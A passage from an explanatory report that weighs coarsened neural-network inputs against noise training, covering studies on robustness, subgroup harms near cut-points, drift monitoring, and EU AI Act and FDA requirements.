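The noise-training figures are too optimistic, however, because the group trained a separate network for each level of test noise, and a deployed product usually has just one network. The same group's *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) tested networks trained at one fixed noise strength. Such a network achieved 72.3% of the matched networks' performance on CIFAR-10 and 38.5% on the harder Tiny ImageNet, measured as the area under the curve of accuracy against noise. Drawing a new noise strength at random during training raised these figures to 97.3% and 89.9%. Even with a fixed strength,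 noise training beat 4-bit quantisation on a small network.

Both studies put noise into every layer and quantised the weights and internal values as well, so they don't directly test coarsened inputs. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) comes closer because it added noise only to the inputs. It trained networks to control five simulated robots, with 3 to 8 bits per input. These controllers matched or beat full-precision ones when the noise was strong. Kresse and Lampert suggest that small noise sometimes pushes a reading into the next bin during training, which forces the network to act similarly in neighbouring bins.

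If that is right, coarsening works partly as a kind of noise training and should be compared with a full-precision controller trained on noisy inputs. Kresse and Lampert don't report that comparison. Their quantised controllers also had low-precision weights, and four of the five had smaller hidden layers, so the coarser inputs may not be the cause of the improvement. One of the robots, HalfCheetah, began to lose reward with inputs at 5 bits, which they attribute to the network no longer being able to tell similar sensor states apart.

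Coarser inputs can also make a network more vulnerable to noise. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) compared language models that received speech as codes from a fixed list with models that received it as continuous numbers. The models given codes did significantly worse on two datasets with background noise. Extra training raised their accuracy at identifying a speaker's intent from 57.04% to 66.36%, while the continuous models gained little because they already depended less on the training conditions.

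Training with noise can also lower accuracy on cleaner inputs. In *Low-Rank Frequency Convolution and Noise-Range Augmentation for Real-Time Pitch Estimation* (2026), a network for detecting musical pitch was right only 2.4% of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 decibels, where the noise is a hundred times as powerful as the sound. Training at that level raised this to 22.4% but lowered accuracy by about ten points at 10 decibels, where the noise is mild. Smaller amounts of noise can leave accuracy unchanged or improve it. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), slight noise in training gave the best accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) found that the best amount of corruption in training is roughly the amount expected in use.

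In the 2024 study's runs on tables of measurements with noise in both the training and test data, coarsening kept accuracy steadiest on the two large datasets. The comparison is rough, but coarsening remains a plausible choice for large, noisy tables.

A network trained with noise still needs exact inputs, so it can't replace one that uses coarse inputs when a sensor can send only a few bits, when users should reveal only an age range, or when engineers plan to check every cell. Coarsening is required in those cases, so the useful comparison is between different ways of coarsening.

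### What an average can hide

A small drop in overall accuracy, such as two points, could fall entirely on a few people. Suppose the raw-input network is right 92% of the time for every user. If coarsening lowers accuracy to 52% for 5% of users and leaves the rest unaffected, overall accuracy is still 90%.

Coarsening is most likely to harm people whose values lie close to a cut-point. Suppose a feature has bins 10 units wide and its readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the true values are evenly spread, about 8% of readings land in the wrong bin. In a subgroup whose true values all lie within 1 unit of a cut-point, about 32% do. Such a subgroup could be patients on a drug that keeps a blood measurement near a clinical threshold, or machines that all run at one standard speed. No published study seems to have measured how much worse networks with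 coarsened inputs do on groups like these. Before release, a developer can look for such groups by counting how many cases in each group lie within one standard deviation of measurement error from a cut-point.

#### When the inputs drift

Conditions also change after release. Suppose a feature coded in deciles is normally distributed and its average later rises by half a standard deviation, perhaps because a sensor has aged. The top bin's share of cases then rises from 10% to 22%, and the bottom bin's falls to 4%. The network can't use this feature to distinguish between the cases in the top bin, which are now more numerous, and it has less use for what it learned about the bottom bin.

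Coarsening can reduce the effect of some kinds of drift. A network that takes raw inputs may behave erratically on values far above its training range, while a coarsened one treats them like any other value in the top bin. But this can also hide faults, since an impossibly high value from a broken sensor falls in the same bin as valid high readings.

Recomputing the deciles on recent data would even out the bins again, but it would also change what each code means. A reading that used to be coded 8 might now be coded 7, and the network's weights would still reflect the old meaning. Anyone who moves the cut-points should therefore retrain and retest the network.

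### What to monitor after release

Bin counts are the easiest to monitor because they need no labels. Among 1,000 new cases, the share in a bin that should hold 10% has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, so a share of 13% is a strong sign of change. But with 60 features and ten bins each, chance alone would push one or two of the 600 bins more than three standard errors away at every check, so an alarm should require a larger shift or one that persists.

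Bin counts can't show whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed, so some cases also need a checked answer. The most useful things to track are:

- the share of inputs that are noisy, since the decision to coarsen may rest on it
- misses and false alarms separately, for each important subgroup
- how often cases with a given predicted probability turn out positive
- the share of readings close to a cut-point
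- raw values outside the training range, if the system is allowed to keep them

It also helps to run the raw-input network on the same cases, without acting on its answers, because the better choice can change. In the invented example, the coarsened network becomes the worse choice if better sensors cut the noisy share from 30% to 10%.

### What do the rules require?

Neither European nor American rules forbid a higher test loss. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers must declare their accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum accuracy, so it seems to allow a network that gives up some accuracy on clean inputs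 for more on noisy ones, if both levels suit its purpose. If a provider declared only an average, users could not tell which conditions it describes.

These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Companies that follow official *harmonised standards* can presume that they comply, but only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions. For now, companies have to rely on unofficial help such as Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist that includes documented error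 rates, tests under difficult conditions and an alert when performance drops.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it recommends that developers validate a device on data from different sites than the training data and plan their subgroup analysis in advance. Both recommendations bear directly on coarsening. A new site's instruments may be calibrated differently, which would shift readings across cut-points. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

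The FDA has finished a related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on how a manufacturer and the agency can agree in advance on a plan for changing a device's AI. Such a plan could cover when to move cut-points and how to retest the network afterwards. The agency has also asked for comments on how to measure devices' performance in real use and what should trigger a response. The comment period closed in December 2025, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler.

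### The case against accepting the loss

The main objection to accepting a higher test loss is that held-out data may be the only evidence of how a network will perform in use. The higher test loss is measured, but the share of noisy inputs, the type of noise and how much each error matters are often guessed. Someone who wants to deploy a coarsened network can usually find guesses that justify doing so.

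Even the measured difference is uncertain. If the two networks in the invented example disagree about the correct answer on 10% of 1,000 clean test cases, a 2-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 4 points. If we treat the 8-point gain on noisy inputs as exact, the break-even share could be anywhere from 0% to 33%.

Held-out results also often predict performance under changed conditions. Miller and colleagues showed in 2021 that models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data tend to have higher accuracy on shifted data too, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. This pattern suggests that a coarsened network that does worse on held-out data would also do worse on shifted data.

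The tendency for models with better held-out accuracy to do better on shifted data has limits. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) compared 75 image models and found that it held among models of a similar kind, but not between models trained on images alone and those trained on images with text. Raw-input and coarsened-input networks may also differ too much for held-out accuracy to predict which will do better on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the tendency, so that models with better held-out accuracy do worse on shifted data. A network that has memorised wrong labels through irrelevant details is a plausible case of this, whether its inputs are raw or coarsened.

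The objection is therefore strongest when nobody has tested the networks under the conditions meant to justify coarsening. In that case the raw-input network should be the default, unless coarsening is needed for privacy, verification or hardware. A small pilot can often supply the missing evidence. Checking 200 inputs from where the network will run would estimate a noisy share of 20% to within about 6 percentage points. If the estimate is close to the break-even share, the two networks have nearly the same expected loss, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm.
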